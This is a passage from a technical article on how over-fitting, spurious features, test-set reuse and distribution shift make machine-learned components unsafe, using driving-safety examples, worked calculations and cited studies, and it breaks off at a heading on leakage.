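# Over-fitting and feature selection as causes of unsafe behaviour in machine-learned components

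## Learned components and what safety demands of them

Engineers build a machine-learned component of a larger system by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Cars use such components to find pedestrians in camera images, and hospitals use them to read scans. A component can score well in testing and still break a safety requirement in operation. Two causes are over-fitting, where the model or its developers fit chance patterns in the available data, and feature selection, where the model depends on information that is missing, misleading or valid only in the development data. Describing these causes requires terms from both statistics and safety engineering, where "risk" has different meanings.

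### Learning from labelled examples

One example is an obstacle detector, software that receives images from a camera on a car, reports whether a person or object is in the car's path, and can trigger the brakes. The Federal Register's *Federal motor vehicle safety standards automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (2024) amends details of a US standard that requires automatic emergency braking, for pedestrians as well as vehicles, on all new light vehicles. The regulator has since moved to delay the deadline for meeting it, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

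Developers usually build such a detector by supervised learning. They collect inputs, here camera images, and pair each with a label, which is the answer they want, such as a box around the pedestrian or no box. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large vision network has millions or billions of them. A loss function turns the difference between the model's output and the label into a single number, which is zero for a perfect answer and larger for a worse one. The training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian is, so the examples serve as the specification. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image, as a US expert committee observes in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

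Developers divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation data to choose between candidate models and to set whatever the training algorithm leaves open, such as how confident the model must be before its output counts as a detection. They use the test data to estimate how well the finished model will perform on new images, and this estimate is sound only if the test data influenced none of the earlier decisions.

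*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole procedure for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The team generated scenes with pedestrians of eight different appearances. Three appearances went into the development data, which they split roughly 80 to 20 into training and validation sets. They kept all frames from each video in the same set so that the validation set would not contain near-copies of training images. Two more appearances went into an internal test set. The remaining three, including a child, went into a verification set, and engineers who had not helped build the model ran the tests on it. The team used 27,843 validation images to choose the confidence threshold, which largely determines how readily the car brakes unnecessarily. They set it at 0.448, which kept false detections to about one per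 thousand images.

### Empirical risk and true risk

Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label and $L$ for the loss. The empirical risk is the average loss on a sample of $m$ examples:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

The true risk is the expected loss in operation, where $X$ and $Y$ stand for an input and its correct answer drawn at random from the conditions the component will meet:

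$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(h(X), Y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the empirical risk and the true risk are both error rates. A model that makes 30 mistakes on 10,000 test images has an empirical risk of 0.003. Its true risk is the chance that it gets the next image from the road wrong, which developers can only estimate.

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains when the empirical risk can stand in for the true risk. If the sample comes from the same distribution as the operational inputs, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as the sample grows. When the sample is small compared with the flexibility of the model, minimising the empirical risk may leave the true risk high. Even zero loss on the training data does not guarantee low loss on new images. Statistical bounds exist, but the National Academies point out that they rest on assumptions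 that do not hold in practice.

The assumption of a common distribution fails most visibly. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used in development and the data met in operation, and the National Academies describe three causes. The deployed system may enter conditions that the training data barely covered. The training data may come from a simulator, which never exactly matches real roads (Borg and colleagues warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle). Finally, the mix of cases may change. Training tends to reduce overall error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases, so a model trained to read scans at a university hospital can perform worse at a veterans' hospital, where cases that were rare in its training data appear every day.

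### Hazards, requirements and operating conditions

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a situation or behaviour that can lead to harm. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a hazard from current operation, in which driverless taxis drove past ramp-closure signs. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, a definition that does not include prediction error.

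An obstacle detector that can brake a car creates two hazards. It may miss a pedestrian, or it may make an emergency stop for nothing, which is called "ghost braking". Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as more severe, though the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold reduces the first hazard but increases the second.

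A safety requirement is a condition that a component must meet for the system to stay acceptably safe. SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For this requirement, Borg and colleagues set numerical limits that apply once the radar detects an object less than four seconds away. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

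The condition on runs is needed because the 7% limit alone does not prevent several misses in a row. Misses are not independent, since a coat that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause another in the next, a tenth of a second later. If they were independent, five consecutive misses would occur less than twice in a million runs of five frames, because 0.07 to the fifth power is about 0.0000017.

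Requirements apply within an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's is deliberately tiny: single-lane rural roads with clear markings, speeds up to 70 km/h, clear daytime weather, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes the arrangement as a contract. Whenever an input satisfies a set of assumptions $A$ about the operating conditions, the output must satisfy a set of guarantees $G$. Nobody can prove that for every possible image, so the usable version is probabilistic:

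$$P(G \mid A) \ge AC$$

The acceptance criterion, $AC$, is the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. Burton adds that nobody can fully know how likely each input is in a task as complex as driving, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. This is again the gap between empirical and true risk. There is a second gap between what safety requires, $G$, and what the training algorithm minimises, $L$.

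### Why a low average loss is not enough

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, adopted a definition of safety from general engineering, the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if the severity of its effect on people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more information could remove in principle, though perhaps not in practice, and it covers cases where the probabilities are unknown.

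Minimising the average loss addresses, on his account, only part of this. One trouble is that the usual loss measures the distance between prediction and label, with no regard to consequences. Imagine two detectors that each process 10,000 images. One makes 100 errors, all of them on parked cars far off to the side; the other makes 50, all of them on people directly ahead at dusk. The second has half the empirical risk, and no one should let it near a brake pedal. (Error rates for separate subgroups would expose the difference.)

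His other objections concern what the developers do not know. The training data may come from a different distribution than the operational inputs, and the developers may have no way to find out. Even a sample from the right distribution contains few or no examples of rare situations, so the output there depends almost entirely on the model's inductive bias, its built-in way of filling gaps. Finally, the theory relies on averages over many cases. A diagnostic model that a clinic uses on a handful of patients can perform far worse on them than its true risk would suggest, even if no better model exists.

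A better choice of loss function can answer part of this objection to machine learning. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, accept that a loss can include harm to people and can vary with the input, and the National Academies recommend training that weights errors by the severity of the scenario. These measures address the complaint about consequences but do little about ignorance, because a heavy weight on pedestrians at night has no effect if the data contain no pedestrians at night. Some decision theorists would reply that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, leaving nothing separate to minimise. Varshney still keeps the distinction, but the dispute matters less to a developer than it seems to, since someone would still have to choose the probabilities of unseen conditions without data.

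The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, while safety standards provide for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is per image and the second is normally per hour of operation. The committee still considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The rest of the system therefore has to keep the model's mistakes from causing harm.

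### From a flawed model to an unsafe action

Burton's causal model traces how a machine-learned model comes to cause an unsafe action. A limitation in the training data or the model's architecture, for example, can leave the model with an insufficiency, a standing weakness such as poor detection of people half hidden by parked vans. The model gives a wrong output when a particular input, the triggering condition, exposes this weakness. Smoke is a plausible trigger for some current vehicles, and in July 2026 the robotaxi company Zoox issued a software recall over it (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*). Post-processing may then check the output for plausibility, compare it with another sensor or suppress it when the input looks unfamiliar. The wrong output leads to an unsafe action only if post-processing fails to compensate.

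A car can sometimes compensate for many missed detections. At 70 km/h, a car that is four seconds from a standing pedestrian has about 78 metres left, and hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, stops it in about 24 metres. If the detector processes ten images a second, it could miss the pedestrian in the first twenty images and the car would still stop in time, but it would not if the detector missed the first thirty.

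Many wrong outputs do not matter for safety. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores errors by the braking or steering they would require of the car. Standard metrics penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. On two public driving data sets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the team's thresholds for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and the team cautions that its scores cannot replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives. Similarly, Borg and colleagues counted a detection as false when the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than half. Two boxes drawn around real pedestrians, one too small and one too large, therefore counted as false positives, although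 braking would have been the right response to both.

Detectors that score highly on conventional metrics can still make errors that lead to severe accidents, according to *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety-based metric. A model can also make a dangerous error about an object it detects. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a truck that the model places too far away, which is more dangerous than placing it too near.

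An unsafe action does not require a coding fault either. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) investigates a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road away from any crosswalk. The system could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and it mispredicted her path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, it recognised a bicycle moving into the car's way 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. Investigators quoted by Fortune (2019) said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Software can implement such a design without any coding fault. The gap was in the system as a whole and has not been shown to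 lie in a learned component, and the human operator on board, the last means of compensation, did not prevent the crash either. Burton's chain is about this kind of failure. He leaves software and hardware faults to the older methods of functional safety, which do not look for weaknesses in a model that runs exactly as its developers built it.

### Over-fitting, feature choice and distribution shift

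An over-fitted model has learned accidents of one particular data set that do not recur, so its error rises on fresh data, even data from the same source. Testing on fresh data from the same source may not reveal a poor choice of features. A feature is a piece of information the model uses, and a spurious feature goes with the correct answer throughout the development data, including fresh samples, but may not do so in operation. The National Academies mention a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs; testing it on more photographs from the same collection would not have revealed the problem. Distribution shift is a difference between two bodies of data, not a defect of the model, and a model that relies on the right features may perform equally well on both.

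Over-fitting, spurious features and distribution shift can combine in a single failure. Suppose the developers train the obstacle detector on film of twelve colleagues walking across a test track, always in sunshine. The network partly memorises the twelve outlines, which is over-fitting, and partly relies on the shadow each person casts, which is a spurious feature. The distribution shifts when the car meets a stranger on an overcast day. Say that a familiar figure with a shadow gets a confidence score of 0.8, that an unfamiliar outline and a missing shadow each lower the score by 0.2, and that the car brakes at 0.45 or above. The stranger scores 0.4, so the car doesn't brake. Tests with strangers in sunshine or with the twelve colleagues under cloud would have recorded no misses, because each person would have scored 0.6.

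## Over-fitting to the training data

A detector that has partly memorised twelve colleagues will make fewer mistakes on those twelve people than on strangers. The generalisation gap measures this difference. It is the true risk minus the empirical risk on the training data:

$$\text{gap}(h) = R(h) - \hat{R}_{\text{train}}(h)$$

In practice, developers use the test error as a substitute for the true risk, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*. Feldman (2019) writes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that deep networks typically reach 95% to 100% accuracy on the training data of standard image and text benchmarks, while their test accuracy is often between 50% and 80%.

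A component can have a small gap between its training error and its true risk and still be unsafe. A detector that never reports a pedestrian misses every pedestrian in both the training and test images, so its gap is close to zero. Safety requirements limit the true risk, or the error rate in some subgroup. The gap still matters because developers who look only at the training error will underestimate the true risk.

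### Bias, variance and noise

The standard account of why the gap arises is easiest to state for a model that predicts a number. Suppose each measurement is $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Imagine that the developers could collect a fresh training set many times and fit a new model $\hat{h}$ each time. The expected squared error on a new measurement at $x$ then splits into three terms:

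$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat{h}(x))^2\big] = \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{h}(x)]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{h}(x) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{h}(x)])^2\big] + \sigma^2$$

The squared bias is the error that remains after averaging over all those models, usually because the model is too rigid to follow $f$. The variance is the spread of the individual models around their average. The noise $\sigma^2$ is error that no model can remove.

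Flexible models tend to have low bias and high variance. The training data contain only the sums $f(x) + \varepsilon$, so fitting the noise $\varepsilon$ reduces the loss just as well as fitting the relationship $f$. A model with more parameters than it needs to fit $f$ will fit both. Developers usually train one model on one training set, so they cannot see how much the model would vary with different training data.

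### An example with stopping distances

Suppose a component predicts a car's stopping distance, and the true distance at a speed of $v$ metres per second is $v^2/10$ metres. Engineers measure it at three speeds, and each measurement is one metre off. They fit two models. The first, $d = 0.02v^2 + 2.4v - 17$, has three adjustable coefficients and passes exactly through all three measurements. The second, $d = cv^2$, has only one, $c$, which comes out at about 0.0988.

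| Speed (m/s) | True distance (m) | Measured (m) | Quadratic (m) | $cv^2$ (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 12.5 | 15.6 | | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| 15 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| 17.5 | 30.6 | | 31.1 | 30.2 |
| 20 | 40 | 39 | 39 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 90 | | 73 | 88.9 |

The quadratic has zero training error. A tester who checked it at 12.5 and 17.5 m/s would find an error of half a metre, less than the measurement error, and would probably pass it. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it predicts a braking distance of 73 metres, but the true distance is 90. A car that starts braking from that speed 73 metres from an obstacle hits it at about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

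The 17-metre error comes entirely from fitting noise in the measurements. The quadratic includes $v^2/10$ as a special case, so with perfect measurements the fit would be exact at every speed. The prediction at 30 m/s is a weighted sum of the three measurements, with weights of 3, −8 and 6, so the measurement errors of −1, +1 and −1 metres contribute −3, −8 and −6 metres. At 12.5 m/s the weights are 0.375, 0.75 and −0.125, and the same errors add up to only half a metre.

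These weights also give the variance. If the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of one metre, the quadratic's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.85 metres at 12.5 m/s and 10.4 metres at 30 m/s. The one-parameter model's prediction at 30 m/s has a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. Neither model has any bias here. The signs of the errors in the table are only slightly unlucky. If each error is equally likely to be plus or minus one metre, the quadratic's prediction at 30 m/s is at least 11 metres short in a quarter of such experiments.

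The one-parameter model does well because its form uses prior knowledge that braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the true distance also included the distance travelled during a one-second reaction time, making it $v + v^2/10$, then $cv^2$ fitted to perfect measurements would predict about 140 metres at 30 m/s instead of the true 120. That error is bias, and more careful measurement would not reduce it.

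### Double descent

The traditional advice is to limit the number of parameters. As a model grows, its test error should follow a U-shaped curve, falling as bias decreases and then rising when the increase in variance outweighs the decrease in bias. However, very large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly often perform better on test data than this curve predicts.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the U is only part of the test-error curve. In one experiment they trained models on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each model combined $N$ fixed random features, and training adjusted only the coefficients. Test error followed the U at first and peaked at $N = 10{,}000$, where the model had just enough parameters to fit every training label but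 no predictive ability. As $N$ rose further, the error fell again, ending below the bottom of the U. The team called this double descent and observed the same shape in small neural networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

Their explanation depends on which perfect fit the training algorithm picks. At the peak, the model can fit the data perfectly in almost only one way, and it must bend sharply to pass through every noisy point. (The quadratic through three measurements likewise has three coefficients for three points.) A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the algorithm picks the fit with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth. In a demonstration with ten data points, a scaled measure of the coefficients' size fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

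So the number of parameters alone is a poor guide to over-fitting. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a perfect fit to ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters. Many image networks of the time had fewer, and for those they still considered the U-shaped curve the better guide. A falling test error can also hide instability. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that test error and bias can fall while variance is still rising, so anyone who wants to know the variance has to measure it directly. A manufacturer that retrains its detector on fresh data could get the same test score but miss different pedestrians.

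### Benign over-fitting and what an average leaves out

A perfect fit to noisy labels can be nearly harmless, and Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in linear regression. They considered models with more parameters than examples and, among all perfect fits, the one with the smallest coefficients. Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels adds this much to the expected squared error:

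$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $k$ is the number of directions in which the inputs vary strongly. $R$ is the effective number of remaining directions, in which the inputs vary only a little. If the variances in those weak directions are $\lambda_i$, then $R = (\sum \lambda_i)^2 / \sum \lambda_i^2$, which equals the number of weak directions when all their variances are equal. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 10,000 weak ones of equal variance, the bracket is 0.11. With a million weak directions it is 0.011. The model still fits all the noise, but the effect is spread over so many weak directions that it barely changes the prediction for a typical input. The inputs' total variance must also be small enough, relative to the sample size, for the model to recover the true relationship.

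Bartlett and colleagues warn that their assumptions do not hold for deep networks. Even in linear regression, whether over-fitting is benign depends on which perfect fit the training algorithm finds. Plain gradient descent, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, but newer optimisers such as Adam and Muon tend towards fits that are small by other measures. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that over-fitting can still be benign for a wide family of these measures, under suitable conditions. It may not be benign when the algorithm minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. They proved that, for inputs that are always plus or minus a fixed amount, the excess error then grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, with a probability that does not shrink as examples are added.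 Earlier results showing benign over-fitting under this minimisation had assumed normally distributed inputs.

All these results concern the average error on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If overturned lorries appear in one of every 100,000 images, missing all of them adds only 0.00001 to that average. In the linear theory, the coefficients still contain the fitted noise, which can cause a large error on an input that is extreme in one of the weak directions, as happened with the quadratic at 30 m/s. The theorems do not bound the error on any single input of this kind.

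### Why a model may need to memorise rare examples

If fitted noise is dangerous, an obvious response is to stop models from memorising individual examples. Feldman argues that this can cost accuracy, and that the cost falls mainly on rare cases. He defines how far a training algorithm memorises the label of example $i$ as a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in the training set}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

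The average of this quantity over the examples and over random training sets equals the expected generalisation gap, so a large gap means that the model has memorised many labels.

Feldman treats the data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. In a long-tailed mixture, rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data, and a training set of $n$ examples will contain just one example from many of them. If such a subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of the data, memorising its one example is likely to improve accuracy on its other members. If it is far rarer than that, memorising the example improves accuracy by almost nothing. The algorithm cannot tell which case applies from a single example. When subpopulations of the useful size are common enough, the most accurate policy is to memorise all the single examples,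 including outliers and some mislabelled ones.

He calculated the added error for 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Each example that is the only one from its subpopulation adds at least 0.47/50,000 to the expected error if the model fails to fit it. About 17% of the examples are of this kind, so an algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

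If the obstacle detector's training set contains one person in a wheelchair and one advertising poster mislabelled as a person, a limit on memorisation strong enough to stop the network memorising the poster may also stop it memorising the wheelchair user. Memorising that wheelchair user helps the network detect the next one only if it treats the two images as similar, an assumption that Feldman calls coupling. In a well-covered subpopulation, however, memorising a wrong label can only do harm, because the network can learn the right label from the other examples.

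In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory by training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is unsurprisingly modest, since the memorised images included outliers and wrong labels as well as unusual but correct examples. More persuasively, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set) for which accuracy depended noticeably on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of these, it depended on just one training image, which in most cases looked like the test image.

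More recent work suggests that memorised examples can also help with new combinations. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the labels of three small images. Ten images of unfamiliar characters appeared once each in the training data, and the test showed them in pairs that were not in that data. One network, which processed each image separately before combining the results, had a test loss of 0.14 when it memorised the training data. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, its training loss rose only from 0.001 to 0.026, but its test loss rose to 0.64. A network that mixed the three images from the start failed with or without strong weight decay, with a test loss of about 23. The experiment favoured memorisation because the test reused the same images from training and their labels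 were correct. Zhou and colleagues expect memorisation to do harm when rare examples have wrong labels or a spurious feature.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) likewise warns that memorisation may hurt when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data sets. The theory is nevertheless a reason against a uniform limit on memorisation in a safety-related component, because the limit may most affect the people whom the training data cover least. More images of wheelchair users would make memorisation less necessary and would help distinguish a real subpopulation from a labelling error.

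### Over-confidence

Over-fitting can also distort a model's confidence in its answers. A classifier usually turns an internal score $s$ into a probability, for two classes by the formula $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Once a flexible network classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce this loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1. Tripling the scores changes no decision, but it turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.9986. Errors on training examples would counteract this exaggeration, because larger scores increase the loss on those examples, but a network that has memorised every label makes no such errors.

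The exaggerated confidence becomes visible on new data. Suppose a detector, partway through training, classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly and gives a probability of 0.9 to every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy, and its average loss is 0.33. After more training, it classifies 92 correctly but gives 0.999 to every answer, right or wrong, which implies a 0.1% chance of error. Its actual error rate has fallen from 10% to 8%, but its average loss has risen to 0.55 because it is so confident in its wrong answers.

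This matters wherever another part of the system relies on the confidence score. Suppose the car slows down whenever the detector's confidence is below 0.95. With the earlier model, the car would slow down for all ten mistakes, but also for the 90 correct answers, which would make it useless in traffic. The later model has a lower error rate, but the car would never slow down for the mistakes it still makes. Real scores vary from image to image and usually carry some information, but Mohseni and colleagues caution that the probabilities from deep networks do not fully represent uncertainty and cannot guarantee that a monitor will predict failures.

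### Robust over-fitting

Ordinary test error can also improve while resistance to disturbed inputs gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found this in networks that developers had trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that an attacker chooses in order to cause a mistake. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging change $\delta$ to each training image and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

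$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta} L\big(h_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big)$$

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The robust error, which is the error rate on test images under attack, was lowest, at 43.2%, about halfway through training, shortly after a scheduled cut in the size of the parameter updates. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on the attacked training images was still falling. Over the same period the error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

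The team also found robust over-fitting on three other image collections. On ImageNet, with a smaller permitted change, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, and there ordinary error rose too, from 37.0% to 50.5%. Larger networks had lower robust error, but it still rose during training, so double descent did not protect against training for too long.

Stopping training early worked better than any other single remedy Rice and colleagues tried, including weight decay. It also made the basic training method about as good as newer algorithms that had seemed to improve on it. To choose the stopping point, they set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and measured the robust error on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% reached by the best model at any point in training. A developer who tracked only the ordinary error on CIFAR-10 would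 have seen no reason to stop.

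## Over-fitting to the test data

Test over-fitting means making repeated choices based on test results until the score no longer estimates performance on new data. It can happen even if no model trains on a test image, because the developers' choices of models, settings and features carry information about the test set into the finished component. Rice and colleagues used set-aside images, not the test set, to choose when to stop training. They also reported the lowest test error at any point in training, which is less trustworthy because finding it meant checking the test set repeatedly and keeping the best result.

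### The best of several equal candidates

Suppose a team has trained $k$ versions of the obstacle detector, all with the same true miss rate $p$, and tests each one on the same $n$ pedestrians. Each measured miss rate varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the lowest measured rate will on average be about

$$p - c_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

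Here $c_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The table assumes a true miss rate of 8%, one percentage point above the limit that Borg and colleagues set for SMIRK.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, 500 pedestrians | Chance that at least one meets the 7% limit, 500 pedestrians | Expected best score, 50,000 pedestrians |
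|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 23% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 73% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 5.7% | over 99% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 5.0% | over 99% | 7.7% |

A team that tests 20 versions on 500 pedestrians will almost certainly find one that appears to meet the requirement, but that version will still miss 8% of pedestrians on the road. In practice, versions share training data and make many of the same mistakes, so 20 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. If some versions really are better, part of the best version's advantage in the test is real.

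The calculation assumes that the team fixed all its versions in advance. Developers usually design each version after seeing the score of the last, and this adaptive reuse can do much more damage. The largest error in any of the scores grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ when the versions are fixed in advance, but it can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$ under adaptive reuse, which Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as exponentially worse in $k$. Suppose someone submits 500 sets of random guesses to a two-class test with 1,000 cases, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all the sets. The best single set will score about 55% and the majority vote about 71%, although both are right only half the time on new cases.

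### Over-fitting in model selection

Over-fitting to the test data biases the score and may also leave the team with a worse model, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They studied the use of cross-validation to choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not determine. Cross-validation divides the data into several parts, called folds, then trains a model on all but one and tests it on the one left out. It repeats this until each fold has served as the test, and the average error guides the choice of hyperparameters.

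One experiment used 1,000 artificial training sets of 64 examples each, and a search algorithm adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. That error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had begun to fit the hyperparameters to random peculiarities of the 64 examples.

They also compared two versions of one classifier on 13 standard data sets. The simpler version had a single setting for its sensitivity to all the input features. The flexible version had a separate setting for each feature, so the search could almost switch off individual features. The flexible version can reproduce the simpler one exactly, so its best possible result is at least as good. But the simpler version had a significantly lower test error on most of the data sets, and the flexible version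 had a significantly lower error on only one. On a heart-disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version scored better on the selection criterion, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version.

More recent evidence suggests that the damage is usually mild. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer reanalysed a large collection of hyperparameter searches in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) and found no such damage in about 60% of them. In some of the rest, the search chose settings that performed worse on new data than the defaults. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times reduced the problem substantially compared with using a single held-out set, as expected if noise in the scores is the cause.

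### Nested cross-validation

A common shortcut is to choose the hyperparameters once, using all the data, and then report the cross-validation error with those hyperparameters fixed. Cawley and Talbot found that this made the error look too low on all 13 data sets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, even though the classifier had only two hyperparameters to tune. The largest bias was on breast-cancer data, where the reported error was 26.3% instead of 27.5%. Several of the biases were as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

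Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the choice inside every fold. With five folds and 20 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and put the first one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to score each of the 20 settings.
3. Take the best setting and train a model with it on all the data outside the first outer fold.
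4. Test that model on the first outer fold, which has influenced neither its parameters nor its settings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other outer folds put aside, and average the five test errors.
6. To build the final model, run the selection procedure once more on all the data.

The average from step 5 estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of settings. The five outer folds may each lead to a different setting, so the average does not describe any single model. Steps 1 to 5 require 505 training runs, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation of the same 20 settings. Most teams could not do that many runs for a large vision network and would normally keep one validation set and one test set instead. Nesting also does not protect a team that looks at the final average, redesigns the procedure and runs it again, because the outer folds then become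 part of the selection.

### Choosing features before splitting the data

The bias can be far larger when developers choose a few features from thousands. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined published claims that tumours could be classified almost without error from the activity of two or three genes. One data set measured 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. When they chose the genes using all 62 samples and then cross-validated the classifier, the estimated error was 6.5% with only three genes. When they repeated the choice of genes within each training fold, it was about 15% for classifiers with more than seven genes. On leukaemia data, the same correction raised the estimated error from zero to about 5%.

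They then randomly shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that the genes contained no information about the labels, and repeated the analysis on 20 shuffled sets. When they chose the genes in advance, the cross-validation error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the choice inside each fold, the error was between 40% and 45%, roughly what guessing would give.

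Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give an artificial example in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generated 50 samples in two equal classes, with 5,000 random features unrelated to the class. They picked the 100 features most correlated with the labels across all 50 samples, then cross-validated a classifier that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour. The cross-validated error averaged 3% over 50 simulations, although the true error is 50%.

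Among 5,000 random features, about 250 will correlate with the labels at the usual 5% significance level by chance. The developers pick the features with the strongest correlations, which were calculated using the labels of the held-out samples too. When cross-validation later hides a sample, the chosen features therefore still fit its label. If the developers had chosen features using the training folds alone, the chance correlations would not have extended to the held-out samples. Lecturers still warn students about this mistake. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* presents the same procedure, with 200 people and 1,000 gene measurements, as the wrong way to cross-validate.

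### Leakage

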